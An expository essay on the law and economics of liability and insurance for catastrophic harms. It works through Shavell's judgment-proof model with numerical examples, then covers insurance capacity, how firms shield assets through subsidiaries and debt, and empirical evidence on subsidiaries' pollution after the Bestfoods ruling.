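# Why Liability and Insurance Fail for Catastrophic Technology Harms

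## What liability and insurance are meant to do

Liability for accidents is a legal duty to pay for harm done to someone else. Tort law determines when that duty arises, such as when a cyclist can collect from the driver who hit her, or a farmer from the upstream factory that polluted his water. Insurance is a contract under which a company takes a fee and promises to pay if a stated loss occurs. The two work together in everyday life. When a driver causes a crash and owes damages, the insurer pays them and probably charges more for the next policy.

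Liability and insurance cope reasonably well with car crashes, because each loss is small relative to the resources of whoever must pay, and because crashes mostly happen one at a time. A nuclear accident, a building material that sickens hundreds of thousands of people, or a wildfire that starts at a power line can cause many losses together. The company responsible may owe many times what it owns, and its insurers may have already declined to cover that kind of loss. Economists call an injurer judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full the damages a court could order. An injurer can be judgment-proof to different degrees. A firm that could pay nine tenths of the worst harm it might cause is judgment-proof for the last tenth.

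### Compensation and deterrence

*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) gives accident law two objectives. It should reduce the risk of accidents and spread the losses from those that still happen, so that people whom a large loss would hurt badly do not bear it alone. Liability reduces risk by deterring injurers and spreads losses by compensating victims.

Liability is an expensive way to compensate people. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the litigants' own time cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. A victim's own health or property insurance can usually pay more easily. But that insurance gives the injurer no reason to be careful, so much of the case for liability rests on deterrence.

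Liability is meant to deter accidents by making the injurer pay for all the harm it causes. The injurer then bears both the cost of its precautions and the cost of its accidents, which are the same costs society wants to keep down. It will therefore keep spending on safety, without being told which precautions to take, as long as another dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm (the probability of an accident multiplied by the size of the harm).

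People and firms have reasons to be careful besides liability. Drivers also fear injury and prosecution, and Shavell suspects that the large volume of American litigation over car accidents may add rather little to road safety. A firm whose product endangers its customers has a commercial reason to take care, at least where customers can see the danger, because they will pay less for the product. The threat of a lawsuit matters more for protecting people who are not customers, such as those who live downwind of a chemical plant, because they do not influence the price of what it makes.

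### Care, activity level and two rules of liability

Shavell uses the example of someone who walks a dog that may bite. *Care* is how safely the owner walks the dog, for instance whether it wears a leash. *Activity level* is whether and how often the owner walks it. The table matches Shavell's figures, which are abstract in the original, to three precautions. A bite causes $100 of harm.

| Precaution on each walk | Cost to owner | Chance of a bite | Expected harm | Total cost |
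|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 15% | $15 | $15 |
| Leash | $3 | 10% | $10 | $13 |
| Leash and muzzle | $6 | 8% | $8 | $14 |

The leash is the best choice because it gives the lowest total of precaution costs and expected harm. A muzzle would prevent another $2 of expected harm but cost another $3. On this view, some people will still be bitten even when owners take the right amount of care.

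Under *strict liability* the owner pays for every bite, however careful she was. Her costs are the figures in the last column, so she picks the leash. Under a *negligence rule* she pays only if she took less care than the law requires. If the court requires a leash, she again picks it, because without it she faces $15 of expected damages, while with it she spends $3 and owes nothing even if the dog bites. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the negligence test as a formula, under which a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the loss times its size.

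So strict liability and negligence produce the same care, provided the court sets the negligence standard correctly. Once it is clear who caused the harm, a court applying strict liability only has to measure it, while a court applying negligence must also establish what the injurer did and what better precautions would have cost and achieved.

Strict liability and negligence also differ in how much of an activity they lead people to do. Suppose a dog owner values the day's first walk at $40, the second at $20, the third at $9 and the fourth at $2. Under strict liability, each walk costs her $3 for the leash and $10 in expected damages, so she stops after two. Under negligence, she doesn't owe damages if she uses the leash, so each walk costs her only $3 and she takes a third. That walk is worth $9 to her but costs her and her neighbours $13 in total. Courts seldom correct this, because they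 consider how she walked the dog and hardly ever whether she should have taken the walk at all.

The difference between negligence and strict liability grows with the harm that remains after every reasonable precaution. It is trivial for keeping a placid dog but can be large for blasting with explosives. The law partly follows this logic. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities.

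### Limited liability and bankruptcy

The argument so far assumes that the injurer can pay. Dangerous technology generally belongs to corporations, and a corporation's debts are its own, not its shareholders'. Under *limited liability*, shareholders can lose only what they invested. If a company with $100 million in assets does $1 billion of harm, the victims ordinarily cannot collect the rest from the shareholders.

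Limited liability lets people invest in many firms that they do not run without risking their homes, and large enterprises would struggle to raise money otherwise. But it treats very different creditors alike. A bank that lends to a risky company can charge more interest or demand collateral, while someone the company injures never agreed to extend it credit and had no chance to negotiate terms.

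Bankruptcy determines how a firm's assets are divided when its debts exceed them. In the United States, a bankruptcy filing halts most lawsuits against the firm and brings the claims before one court. Lenders with collateral are paid first from its value. The costs of the proceeding come next, along with some debts with legal priority, such as certain wages and taxes. Accident victims are ordinarily grouped with suppliers and other unsecured creditors, who share what is left in proportion to their claims. Shareholders come last.

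Suppose the firm with $100 million owes $60 million to a bank that holds collateral, $40 million to suppliers and $160 million to people it has injured. Leaving aside the costs of the proceeding, the bank takes its $60 million. The remaining $40 million must cover $200 million of claims, so the suppliers and victims get 20 cents on the dollar. The victims collect $32 million of their $160 million. Their loss depends on both the firm's total wealth and how much of it the firm had already pledged to others.

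### Premiums, pooling and moral hazard

Insurance can pay for harm that exceeds the injurer's own assets. Economists call a premium, the price of a policy, *fair* when it equals the average payout. For example, a policy that pays $1,000 with a probability of 10% has a fair premium of $100. Real premiums are higher because insurers also have to pay their staff and give investors a return on their capital.

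An insurer can make that exchange safely because it *pools* risks, collecting premiums from many people and paying the few who suffer losses. If 10,000 households each have a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year, any one household will lose either nothing or a crippling amount, but the group can expect about 100 losses. If the losses are independent, the number will nearly always fall between 70 and 130. A premium of $1,000 per household covers the losses in an average year, and a modest reserve covers the excess in bad years.

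Insurance of this kind depends on losses being independent. Shavell's model treats society's losses as predictable because it assumes that accident risks are independent and the population is large. If a single event struck all 10,000 households, the insurer would have $10 million in premiums to cover $1 billion in claims. Technology can produce correlated losses like these without a natural disaster, because a design defect is present in every unit sold.

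The other persistent problem is *moral hazard*, the weaker incentive to avoid a loss that someone else will bear. If the dog owner's insurer can see whether she uses a leash, it can charge $15 a walk without one and $10 with one. The leash costs $3 a walk and saves her $5, so she still uses it. The premium gives her the incentive that the threat of a lawsuit would give her if she were uninsured. If the insurer cannot see whether she uses a leash and covers every bite in full at a flat price, she gains nothing from buying one. Insurers therefore often make the customer pay part of each loss. The leash prevents five bites in every hundred walks, so it saves her more than it costs once her share of each bite exceeds $60.

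Governments have at times distrusted liability insurance for this reason. The Soviet Union banned it, and some American jurisdictions still forbid insurance against punitive damages, which courts impose on top of compensation for the harm to punish bad conduct. Shavell concludes that liability insurance changes the injurer's incentives without abolishing them, and that moral hazard alone gives the state no good reason to interfere with the sale of insurance. That conclusion comes from a model in which injurers can pay what they owe. Shavell treats inability to pay as a separate problem, and finds a stronger case for regulation there.

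### Three ceilings on payment

Money for victims can come from the firm that harmed them, from insurers, or from the public. Each has a limit.

The lowest limit is usually the firm's own assets, which vary enormously. At the low end, Shavell's examples are a person of modest means who starts a devastating fire and a small firm whose product kills many people. At the other extreme, a headline that ran beside Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) described the chipmaker Nvidia as a $5 trillion company. That kind of figure is what investors think the shares are worth. It overstates what victims could collect because it rests on profits the company has yet to earn, and a judgment large enough to threaten those profits would also lower the share price.

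The *capacity* of the insurance market is the largest loss that insurers are able and willing to cover. A rough measure is the capital of reinsurers, the companies that sell insurance to other insurers and so help cover many of the biggest losses. The broker Aon put this capital at a record $790 billion at the end of March 2026, according to Risk & Insurance's *Reinsurance Buyers Gain Pricing Power as Global Capital Hits Record $790 Billion* (2026). The rating agency AM Best and the broker Guy Carpenter count only capital dedicated to reinsurance. Their total was $663 billion at the end of 2025, and Reinsurance News reports that they expect $705 billion at the end of 2026. Ordinary insurers also hold their own capital.

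These sums are ample by the standard of recent disasters. *Global insured catastrophe losses reach $91 bn during 9M 2026* (Beinsure, 2026) reports Aon's estimate that catastrophes worldwide caused $204 billion of economic losses in the first nine months of 2026, of which insurers covered $91 billion. But the same capital backs promises to policyholders everywhere, and no reinsurer would stake all of it on one company or one event. Insurers are therefore willing to cover a single firm for far less than they could in principle pay. A firm's own value can also exceed the capital of the reinsurance industry. On paper, Nvidia alone is worth about six times the capital of the world's reinsurers.

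The state can cover losses beyond insurers' means by taxing and borrowing, but the size of the economy limits how much it can raise. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses International Monetary Fund forecasts from October, puts output for 2026 at $32.6 trillion in the United States and about $128 trillion worldwide. Reinsurers' capital equals roughly 0.6% of the world figure. A government could divert only part of a year's output to victims, because most of it already goes to keeping people fed, housed and at work. A disaster that wrecked production would also add to the losses while reducing the output available to compensate for them.

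When a firm's assets are too small to cover the harm it causes, insurers or taxpayers can largely solve the problem of compensating victims by paying the rest. Their payments do not restore deterrence, because a firm responds to what it will have to pay itself, and money from others does not increase that amount.

If the dog owner has only $50 and a public fund pays the other $50 whenever the dog bites, she is in the same position as someone with a generous insurance policy and no premium to pay. For each walk taken separately, a leash lowers her expected payment from $7.50 to $5. That saves her $2.50, but the leash costs $3, so she doesn't use it. Each walk also costs her only $7.50, compared with $13 for an owner who could pay in full, so she takes a third walk each day. Expected harm rises from $20 a day, with two leashed walks, to $45, with three unleashed ones, even though every victim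 is paid in full.

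## How limited assets weaken the incentive to take care

Economists have worked out in detail how being unable to pay, like the dog owner with only $50, weakens the incentive to take care. Summers (1983), in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, analysed the problem for injurers who cannot buy insurance. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, added insurance and the choice of whether to take up a risky activity at all. Most later work uses or amends Shavell's model.

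### The model

Suppose a firm spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each further dollar lowers it by less. An accident does harm h, and the firm has assets y, which are smaller than h. As with the leash, the best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus expected harm:

x + p(x)h

Under strict liability, a firm that could pay in full would minimise the same sum. But victims can collect no more than y from this firm, so it minimises

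x + p(x)y

A firm with limited assets stops spending on care when another dollar would save it less than a dollar in expected liability payments. Because the firm can't pay for harm beyond its assets, another dollar of care at that point would still prevent more than a dollar of expected harm.

Suppose a firm with $500 million in assets owns a plant where an accident would do $10 billion of harm. Without precautions, the chance of an accident is 1% a year, and each $1 million a year spent on care cuts the remaining chance by 63%. If x is annual spending on care, then in millions of dollars, p(x) = 0.01e^(-x), h = 10,000 and y = 500. The total cost to society, counting both care and expected harm, is x + 100e^(-x), which is lowest when x is ln 100, or about 4.6. The firm can lose only its $500 million, so its own total cost is x + 5e^(-x), which is lowest when x is ln 5, or about 1.6.

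So the firm spends $1.6 million a year on care when it ought to spend $4.6 million, which raises the yearly chance of an accident twentyfold, from 0.01% to 0.2%. The table gives the same calculation for owners of different sizes.

| Firm's assets ($ million) | Care chosen ($ million a year) | Yearly chance of an accident | Care plus expected harm ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1% | 100 |
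| 500 | 1.6 | 0.2% | 21.6 |
| 2,000 | 3.0 | 0.05% | 8.0 |
| 5,000 | 3.9 | 0.02% | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 0.01% | 5.6 |

A firm that could pay half the harm costs society only a little more than one that could pay all of it. Nearly all the waste comes from firms that could pay only a small fraction. The exact figures depend on the formula chosen for p(x), but Shavell proves in general that injurers take no care below some very low level of assets, and that care rises with assets above it.

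Limited assets also distort the firm's decision whether to run the plant at all. The firm's total cost is $2.6 million a year: $1.6 million for care and $1 million in expected payments (a 0.2% chance of losing $500 million). It will therefore run the plant whenever doing so is worth more than $2.6 million a year to it. Society's cost is at least $5.6 million even with the best care, and $21.6 million with the care this firm actually takes. If the plant earns $3 million a year before these costs, its owner gains $0.4 million and society as a whole loses $18.6 million. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

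Larger damages awards do not generally solve the problem. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) points out that a rich firm whose victims manage to sue it only once in twenty accidents has the same incentives as our firm. A court could correct the rich firm's incentives by multiplying damages by twenty. Our firm already loses all its assets in an accident, so multiplying damages would not change its incentives.

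When accidents vary in size, a court can partly restore the incentive to take care by charging a firm the average harm instead of the actual harm. Suppose nine accidents in ten do $100 million of harm and the tenth does $1.1 billion, an average of $200 million. A firm with $300 million that is charged for the actual harm expects to pay only $120 million per accident, because it cannot cover the largest one. If the court charges $200 million every time, the firm can always pay and its incentive is right. *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) shows that this works only if the firm's assets are at least as large as the average harm. It also works only for precautions that make accidents rarer, because a firm charged the same amount for every accident has no reason to make accidents smaller.

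### Why negligence does better, and an objection

Now suppose the court applies a negligence rule and sets the required care at the efficient level, $4.6 million a year. For the firm with $500 million in assets, compliance costs $4.6 million and the cheapest way of falling short costs $2.6 million, as before, so the firm ignores the standard and behaves as it would under strict liability.

A richer firm has more to lose by falling short of the negligence standard. In this example, any firm with at least $100 million that falls short spends ln(y/100) on care and expects to pay $1 million in damages. It complies once that total exceeds ln 100, the cost of meeting the standard. This happens when its assets pass 10,000/e, or about $3.7 billion. *Optimal Negligence Rule Under Limited Liability* (Ganuza and Gomez, 2003) uses an equivalent formula and gets the same fraction of the harm, 1/e. Under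 strict liability, a firm of that size would spend $3.6 million on care and have accidents nearly three times as often as under negligence.

The difference arises because the final $1 million of care makes a payout less likely under strict liability, but frees the firm from liability altogether under negligence. Even a firm that could pay only 37% of the harm therefore finds that spending worthwhile under negligence. Too many plants still run under negligence, as they do even when firms can pay in full. A complying firm operates whenever the plant is worth more than $4.6 million, although the cost to society is $5.6 million.

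Ganuza and Gomez add that a court can sometimes get a firm to take more care by lowering the standard it must meet. The $500 million firm will not spend $4.6 million on care to escape liability, but it would spend $2.6 million, because falling short of the standard would cost it that much. If the court required only $2.6 million of care, the chance of an accident would drop from 0.2% to about 0.07%. To set the standard, the court would need to know roughly how wealthy the firm is, and a standard low enough for poor firms would be too lax for rich ones.

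The argument so far assumes that a negligent firm pays for every accident it has. Grady (1983) and Kahan (1989) objected that a careless injurer owes nothing for harm that proper care would not have prevented. Stremitzer and Tabbach (2014), in *The Robustness Case for Proportional Liability*, retell Kahan's example of a cricket ground whose owner should have built a ten-foot fence but built a nine-foot one. The owner is liable for a ball that crosses between nine and ten feet, but not for one that clears ten feet, since the proper fence would not have stopped it either.

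The objection removes most of the reward for compliance. Consider a firm with $5 billion that can meet the standard for $4.6 million a year. If it falls short, it spends $3.9 million on care and has a 0.02% yearly chance of an accident. If it had to pay for every accident, its expected liability would be $1 million, for a total of $4.9 million, so it would comply. But half of those accidents would have happened even with proper care. If the court excuses the firm from that half, its total falls to $4.4 million, and it no longer complies. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan prove that in Shavell's model no firm that cannot pay in full complies, and each takes exactly the care it would take under strict liability.

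The strength of the objection depends on what a court can find out afterwards. The owner of the cricket ground can point to the height of the ball, but after an explosion or a release of radiation, nobody may be able to say whether another inspection would have prevented it. Stremitzer and Tabbach report that courts often award full damages in such cases once the victim has shown that the negligence increased the risk. In 1984, for instance, the Supreme Court of New Jersey relaxed the proof of causation for a malpractice claim on those grounds. If courts generally do this, Shavell's result still holds.

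It also survives under *proportional liability*, where a negligent injurer pays after every accident but the court reduces the damages by the chance the accident would have happened anyway. For the firm with $5 billion, that chance is one half, so it would owe $5 billion after any accident, which is still everything it has. It therefore faces the same expected payment as under full liability, and complies. Stremitzer and Tabbach show that this holds generally when the standard is set at the efficient level.

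The choice of rule affects how firms behave if they could pay a large share of the harm, which in this example means firms with between $3.7 billion and $10 billion in assets. The firm with $500 million spends $1.6 million on care under every rule, unless the court lowers the standard of care for that firm.

### Why such firms buy little insurance

Insurance could in principle restore the firm's incentive to take care if the premium depended on how much care the firm took. A fully insured firm would then spend $4.6 million on care, pay a fair premium of $1 million, and operate only if the plant was worth more than $5.6 million a year.

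But the firm's total cost without insurance is only $2.6 million. Full cover would cost it another $3 million a year, mainly to protect other people. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 might cause $100,000 of harm. If he buys full cover, 70% of his premium pays for losses he would not bear without insurance. For the owner of the plant, the share is 95%. Shavell credits the legal scholar Guido Calabresi with first stressing this point, in 1970.

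A smaller policy is no better. If the firm buys $5 billion of cover and then has its accident, the victims collect $5 billion from the insurer, are still $5 billion short, and take the firm's $500 million as well. Its shareholders lose everything, just as they would have without the policy. Only cover above $9.5 billion would protect any of the firm's own money.

A *risk-neutral* injurer, who cares only about the average outcome, buys no insurance if his assets are smaller than the harm. A *risk-averse* injurer, who would pay extra to avoid a gamble, buys it only if he has enough to protect. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of owing $100,000, and his satisfaction from wealth rises with its square root (a common textbook way to represent risk aversion). The fair premium for full cover is $10,000, and he is better off buying it only if he has more than about $53,000. If he had $30,000, he would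 be paying a third of his wealth to avoid a 10% chance of losing it all.

Shavell finds two further reasons for low demand for insurance. If insurers cannot observe how much care their customers take, moral hazard leads them to offer only partial cover, which is worth less to customers, so more of them go without. Under a negligence rule, an injurer with enough assets to make compliance worthwhile complies and has no liability to insure, while one too poor to find compliance worthwhile is also too poor to want a policy. This second result assumes that courts never make mistakes. A careful party who fears that a court will wrongly find it negligent may well want insurance.

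Many firms with limited assets do buy liability policies. The model does not rule this out, because all accidents in it are the same size. When losses vary, Shavell notes, a risk-averse party may want partial cover. A firm might insure against the ordinary accidents it could otherwise pay for, but not against a catastrophe. Its policy would then do little to make it more careful to avoid one. This is one argument for requiring firms to buy insurance or hold a minimum level of assets.

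### Precautions that make an accident smaller

In Shavell's model, care makes accidents less likely but not less severe. This describes a pilot's care in avoiding a crash, but not a lifeboat, which reduces the harm from a shipwreck without preventing one. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest analyze precautions that reduce severity and find that the injurer tends to take either the right amount of care or none.

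Suppose a chemical plant has a 1% chance of a leak each year, whatever anyone does. A leak would cause $1 billion of harm, or $200 million if the plant has a containment system, which costs $4 million a year. The system is worthwhile for society because it reduces the total of precaution costs and expected harm from $10 million a year to $6 million.

Under strict liability, an owner with $500 million faces an expected cost of $6 million with the system and $5 million without it (a 1% chance of losing everything). The owner therefore doesn't install the system, even though it could easily pay for the harm from a contained leak. It would install the system only if it had at least $600 million, which is the $200 million harm from a contained leak plus $400 million (the system's $4 million cost divided by the 1% probability).

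Liability also gives a judgment-proof firm no reason to pay for measures that would reduce the harm from a disaster but leave it far above what the firm owns. For example, if a cheap device could halve the $10 billion of harm the plant might cause, installing it would save the $500 million firm nothing, because the firm would lose $500 million either way.

A negligence rule helps here too. If the court requires the containment system, the owner with $500 million will install it, because complying costs $4 million and not complying carries an expected loss of $5 million. The causation objection does not change this, because even after the court deducts the $200 million of harm that a contained leak would have caused anyway, the remaining $800 million exceeds the owner's assets.

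Dari Mattiacci and de Geest find that injurers who can choose the likelihood and severity of an accident separately may spend too much on making accidents less likely. A shipowner who saves money on lifeboats could lose his whole fortune in a wreck, while an owner with enough lifeboats would owe a moderate sum. The first owner may therefore buy better navigation equipment than is socially optimal, resulting in fewer but far worse wrecks for his passengers.

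### Care paid for out of the assets at stake

Shavell also assumes that care does not reduce the assets available to victims. This assumption fits care that consists of effort, such as a driver's attention. It also fits a firm protected by a liability cap, because the cap stays the same however much the firm spends on care. But a railway that installs crossing gates pays for them with money that accident victims might otherwise have collected. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that an injurer in this position may take too much care as well as too little.

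Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, explain how limited assets can either weaken or strengthen a firm's incentive to take care. If an accident would bankrupt the firm, victims could not collect money it had already spent on care. Spending a dollar on care therefore leaves the firm worse off only if no accident happens, so the expected cost of that dollar is 1 − p(x), where p(x) is the probability of an accident when the firm spends x on care. This discount encourages care, while the firm's inability to pay in full discourages it, and either effect can be larger.

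The discount is negligible for rare catastrophes. When the yearly chance of an accident is 0.2%, a dollar of care costs the firm 99.8 cents. If the example is reworked on Beard's assumption, the $500 million firm spends about $1,200 a year less on care, because its spending on care leaves it slightly less to lose. The only firms in the example that take excessive care are those with assets in a band about $1 million wide, just above $10 billion, and they overspend by no more than about $100 a year. Beard's result matters more where accidents are common and the injurer has almost enough assets to pay for them.

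Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, find that injurers overspend only on precautions that make accidents less likely. The discount on precautions is never enough to make an insolvent injurer pay for one that only limits the damage.

The causation objection is stronger when the firm pays for care out of the assets at stake. The discount applies only when the firm has to pay damages, and a negligent firm pays them less often if the court excuses it from accidents that would have happened anyway. A negligence rule can therefore lead to less care than strict liability. MacMinn (2002) reaches this conclusion in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* for both companies and risk-averse individuals. In the plant example, the difference is again trivial because the discount is trivial.

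### Individuals and firms

Attitudes to risk can create an exception. Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, shows that some people who could not pay for the full harm take more care than some who could. Extra wealth always makes people who could not pay in full more careful, because they have more to lose. For people who could already pay, extra wealth makes the loss easier to bear, so they may take less care. In Friehe's numerical example, people whose assets are between 90% and 100% of the harm take more care than people whose assets are at least 156% of it.

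This result compares people who could almost pay for the harm with people who could pay easily. It gives no reason to expect much care from someone who could pay only a twentieth of the harm, since care still falls as assets fall below the harm. It also applies poorly to large companies. Their shareholders can spread their money over many firms, so losing one hurts them much less than bankruptcy hurts a person, and economists usually treat such companies as roughly risk-neutral. A family business whose owners have all their money in it is closer to Friehe's individuals, as is a manager who would lose a job and a reputation in a disaster, if the manager rather than the shareholders sets safety spending.

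The main results do not depend on risk aversion, so they apply directly to firms. These results include the shortfall in care, the excess of risky activity, the all-or-nothing choice about measures that limit damage, and the advantage of a negligence rule where the causation objection does not defeat it. The insurance result is starker for firms, because a risk-neutral company that cannot pay for the harm buys no cover, whereas a risk-averse person with moderate wealth may buy full cover.

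Shavell's model also takes the injurer's assets as given. But a company can decide how much wealth to keep in the business that runs the dangerous plant, which is harder for a person to do with their own assets before an accident.

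## How firms keep assets out of victims' reach

Suppose the $500 million firm from the earlier example owns a plant worth $100 million, other property worth $300 million and $100 million in cash, and has no debts. An accident would do $10 billion of harm but leave the firm's own property intact. As things stand, the victims could take the whole $500 million.

The owners can reduce that sum by moving the plant into a subsidiary, a separate company whose shares the firm owns. Limited liability protects a parent company as it protects any other shareholder, so victims can collect only what the subsidiary has. The firm can also borrow $400 million, with the plant and the other property as collateral, and pay the money out to its shareholders. After an accident, the lender takes its $400 million before the victims get anything. Or the firm can pay out its existing cash as a dividend. The table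 uses the same formula for accident risk as before.

| Step taken | Assets of the company running the plant ($ million) | Secured debt ($ million) | Left for victims ($ million) | Care chosen ($ million a year) | Yearly chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0 | 500 | 1.6 | 0.2% |
| Plant moved to a subsidiary | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| Borrowing against property | 500 | 400 | 100 | 0 | 1% |
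| Cash paid out | 400 | 0 | 400 | 1.4 | 0.25% |

Borrowing protects the owners only if the company pays the money out, because victims could otherwise seize it. American courts can recover a payment that a company made to cheat its creditors, or one that left it insolvent, but generally only if the payment was recent. A dividend paid ten years before an unexpected accident is safe. Companies therefore do best to move assets out of reach before anyone is hurt, although some asbestos defendants split into separate companies after the claims had arrived.

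Paying profits out early also undermines Beard's finding that a firm may take too much care if it pays for safety with money it would lose anyway in an accident. According to *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997), a firm acting for its shareholders would pay out spare money at once rather than leave it exposed to claims, so each dollar spent on care costs the shareholders a full dollar.

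### Small firms in dangerous industries

In 1990 the United States passed a law that in effect removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills. As van 't Veld and colleagues recount, Royal Dutch/Shell and Elf Aquitaine said they would cut shipments to the United States in vessels they owned or managed. A Texas trader offered to take ownership of refiners' oil while it was at sea, along with the liability, for at least 10 cents a barrel. Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading with the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Most of that period came before the new law, so the law can explain at most part of the increase.

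Hazards that take decades to cause disease give firms more time to shield their assets. A company that exposes workers to a dangerous substance today may not face claims for twenty years, and by then a small contractor that did the work may have closed. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argued that large firms would therefore hand their most dangerous tasks to small ones. They analysed how small firms entered American industries between 1967 and 1980, and linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in the entry of small corporations into risky sectors.

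That pattern fits their argument, but small firms enter industries for many reasons, and a count of new firms does not show whether they took over work that larger ones had given up. The pattern does suggest a drawback of relying on liability alone. Stricter liability gives small firms an advantage over equally efficient large ones, because small firms can leave more of the harm they cause uncompensated.

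### When secured debt improves care

Che and Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, found that for a fixed amount of borrowing, secured debt makes firms more careful, even though it leaves less money for victims.

Suppose an entrepreneur borrows $60 million to build a plant that will be worth $100 million. The plant has a 20% chance of an accident that would cause $200 million of harm. She can halve that chance with effort that she values at $3.7 million, but the lender cannot see whether she makes the effort. This example ignores interest.

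If the lender ranks ahead of victims, it gets its $60 million whether or not there is an accident. The entrepreneur keeps $40 million if there is no accident. The precaution makes an accident 10 percentage points less likely, which is worth $4 million to her, so she takes the precaution.

If victims rank first, the lender gets nothing after an accident, so it has to charge more. Even a lender that expected her to be careful would need $66.7 million if there was no accident. That would leave her $33.3 million, and the precaution would be worth only $3.3 million to her, so she skips it. The lender foresees this and demands $75 million, which weakens her incentive further. Raising the $60 million by selling shares has a similar effect, because the new shareholders also lose everything in an accident and so want a larger share of the profits.

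But the entrepreneur can choose how much to borrow. A lender with priority would lend the full $100 million, and she could keep the extra $40 million, which is more than the $32.3 million she can expect from the smaller loan after allowing for her effort. She then has nothing to lose, so she takes no precaution and leaves nothing for victims.

Che and Spier conclude that firms borrow too much when lenders have priority, and take too little care when victims do. They prefer a compromise that gives lenders priority only up to a limit. In the example, giving lenders priority for only the first $60 million would remove the gain from borrowing more, and the entrepreneur would still take the precaution. To set the limit well, lawmakers would need some idea of how much each kind of business has to borrow.

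### Is liability dying?

In *The Death of Liability*, LoPucki (1996) predicted that fewer and fewer companies would pay damages. He argued that computers were making it cheap to keep track of complicated arrangements of subsidiaries, secured loans and assets held abroad. Competition would then push firms to adopt these arrangements, because a company that remained able to pay damages would have higher costs than its rivals.

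White (1998), in *Corporate Judgment Proofing*, examined the accounts of public companies and found no general move to put assets beyond victims' reach through secured debt. This is good evidence against the prediction that firms in general will shield assets this way. Large companies have reasons to keep assets free of lenders' claims, such as being able to borrow quickly in a crisis. But public accounts usually combine a parent with its subsidiaries, so they can show large assets for the group even when the subsidiary that runs its most dangerous plant owns very little.

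The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* (2024) describes research by Juyoung Lee and Pratima Bansal on 7,400 sites belonging to the 67 largest American chemical groups. The most polluting sites were overwhelmingly far from the parent in the chain of ownership, especially when the parent was based in a state with strict environmental rules. Where the home state's rules were weak, a polluting site was almost as likely to belong to the parent itself. One would expect this pattern if the groups were shielding themselves, but it does not establish their motives.

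### Subsidiaries' pollution after Bestfoods

Better evidence comes from a change in the law. The American Superfund law of 1980 makes the owners and operators of a contaminated site pay to clean it up, even after it has closed. Congress did not explain when a parent company counts as the operator of a subsidiary's plant, and regional appeals courts disagreed. Some held parents liable if they controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Others held them liable only if there was fraud or similar abuse that would have led a court to ignore the legal separation between the companies anyway. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods* in 1998. A parent would now be liable as an operator only if it had taken part in running the plant, beyond supervising the subsidiary in the normal way.

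The ruling reduced parents' liability in about half the country and changed little elsewhere. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) compared plants in the two areas from 1994 to 2003, using a sample of 6,953 parent companies. In their main analysis, they compared plants with the same parent and allowed for national trends in each chemical.

Toxic releases into the ground, the main target of Superfund clean-ups, rose by 5–9% at plants whose parent companies gained protection from the ruling, relative to other plants. The increase was about 17% for subsidiaries of publicly traded companies. Plants without a parent company showed no increase, which makes a regional cause such as a local boom less likely. Pollution-reducing changes to equipment and production processes fell by 15–17%, while output and employment barely changed, so the ruling seems to have reduced care without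 changing the activity level. The effects were concentrated in financially weak subsidiaries, as the theory predicts, because a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay.

The figures for releases are uncertain. Nearly 85% of the records show no ground releases. To include them, Akey and Appel analysed the logarithm of one plus the number of pounds released. Their 5–9% is an increase relative to the average of that logarithm, not in the number of pounds. A Poisson regression, which estimates the average number of pounds directly, gives a fall of about 5% on the same data. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a quarter, so it neither confirms nor refutes the original finding.

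Poisson regression isn't necessarily the better method, either. Capponi and Qu (2025), in *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance*, show that it can perform poorly on data with many zeros and uneven variation. The decline in pollution prevention is firmer evidence because Akey and Appel measured whether a plant had taken preventive steps, which didn't require a logarithm. This decline shows that parent companies' liability affects care, but it is still uncertain how many more pounds of waste went into the ground.

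### Reaching the shareholders

Making parent companies liable for their subsidiaries would let victims reach the parent's assets, but the whole group may still own too little to pay for the harm it can do. Hansmann and Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, proposed making shareholders liable too. If a company could not pay the people it injured, its shareholders would owe the rest in proportion to their holdings. Lenders and suppliers, who can negotiate their terms, would still have no claim on shareholders.

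Suppose the $500 million firm has 10 million shares worth $50 each. An accident that does $10 billion of harm would leave victims $9.5 billion short, so shareholders would owe $950 per share. Someone who had invested $5,000 would owe another $95,000.

The threat of such a debt would affect the share price long before any accident. At the firm's present level of care, the chance of an accident is 0.2% a year, and the expected debt is $1.90 a share. The efficient level of care would reduce the expected debt to about 10 cents and cost only 30 cents a share more, so investors who could observe the firm's level of care would want it to spend the extra money.

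Under proportionate unlimited liability, each shareholder pays damages only in proportion to their stake, so the wealth of the other shareholders does not matter. If victims could instead collect everything from any one shareholder, a rich investor would avoid companies with poor co-owners, and the same share would be worth different amounts to different people. Proportionate liability avoids this, which answers an old argument that unlimited liability would make shares hard to trade.

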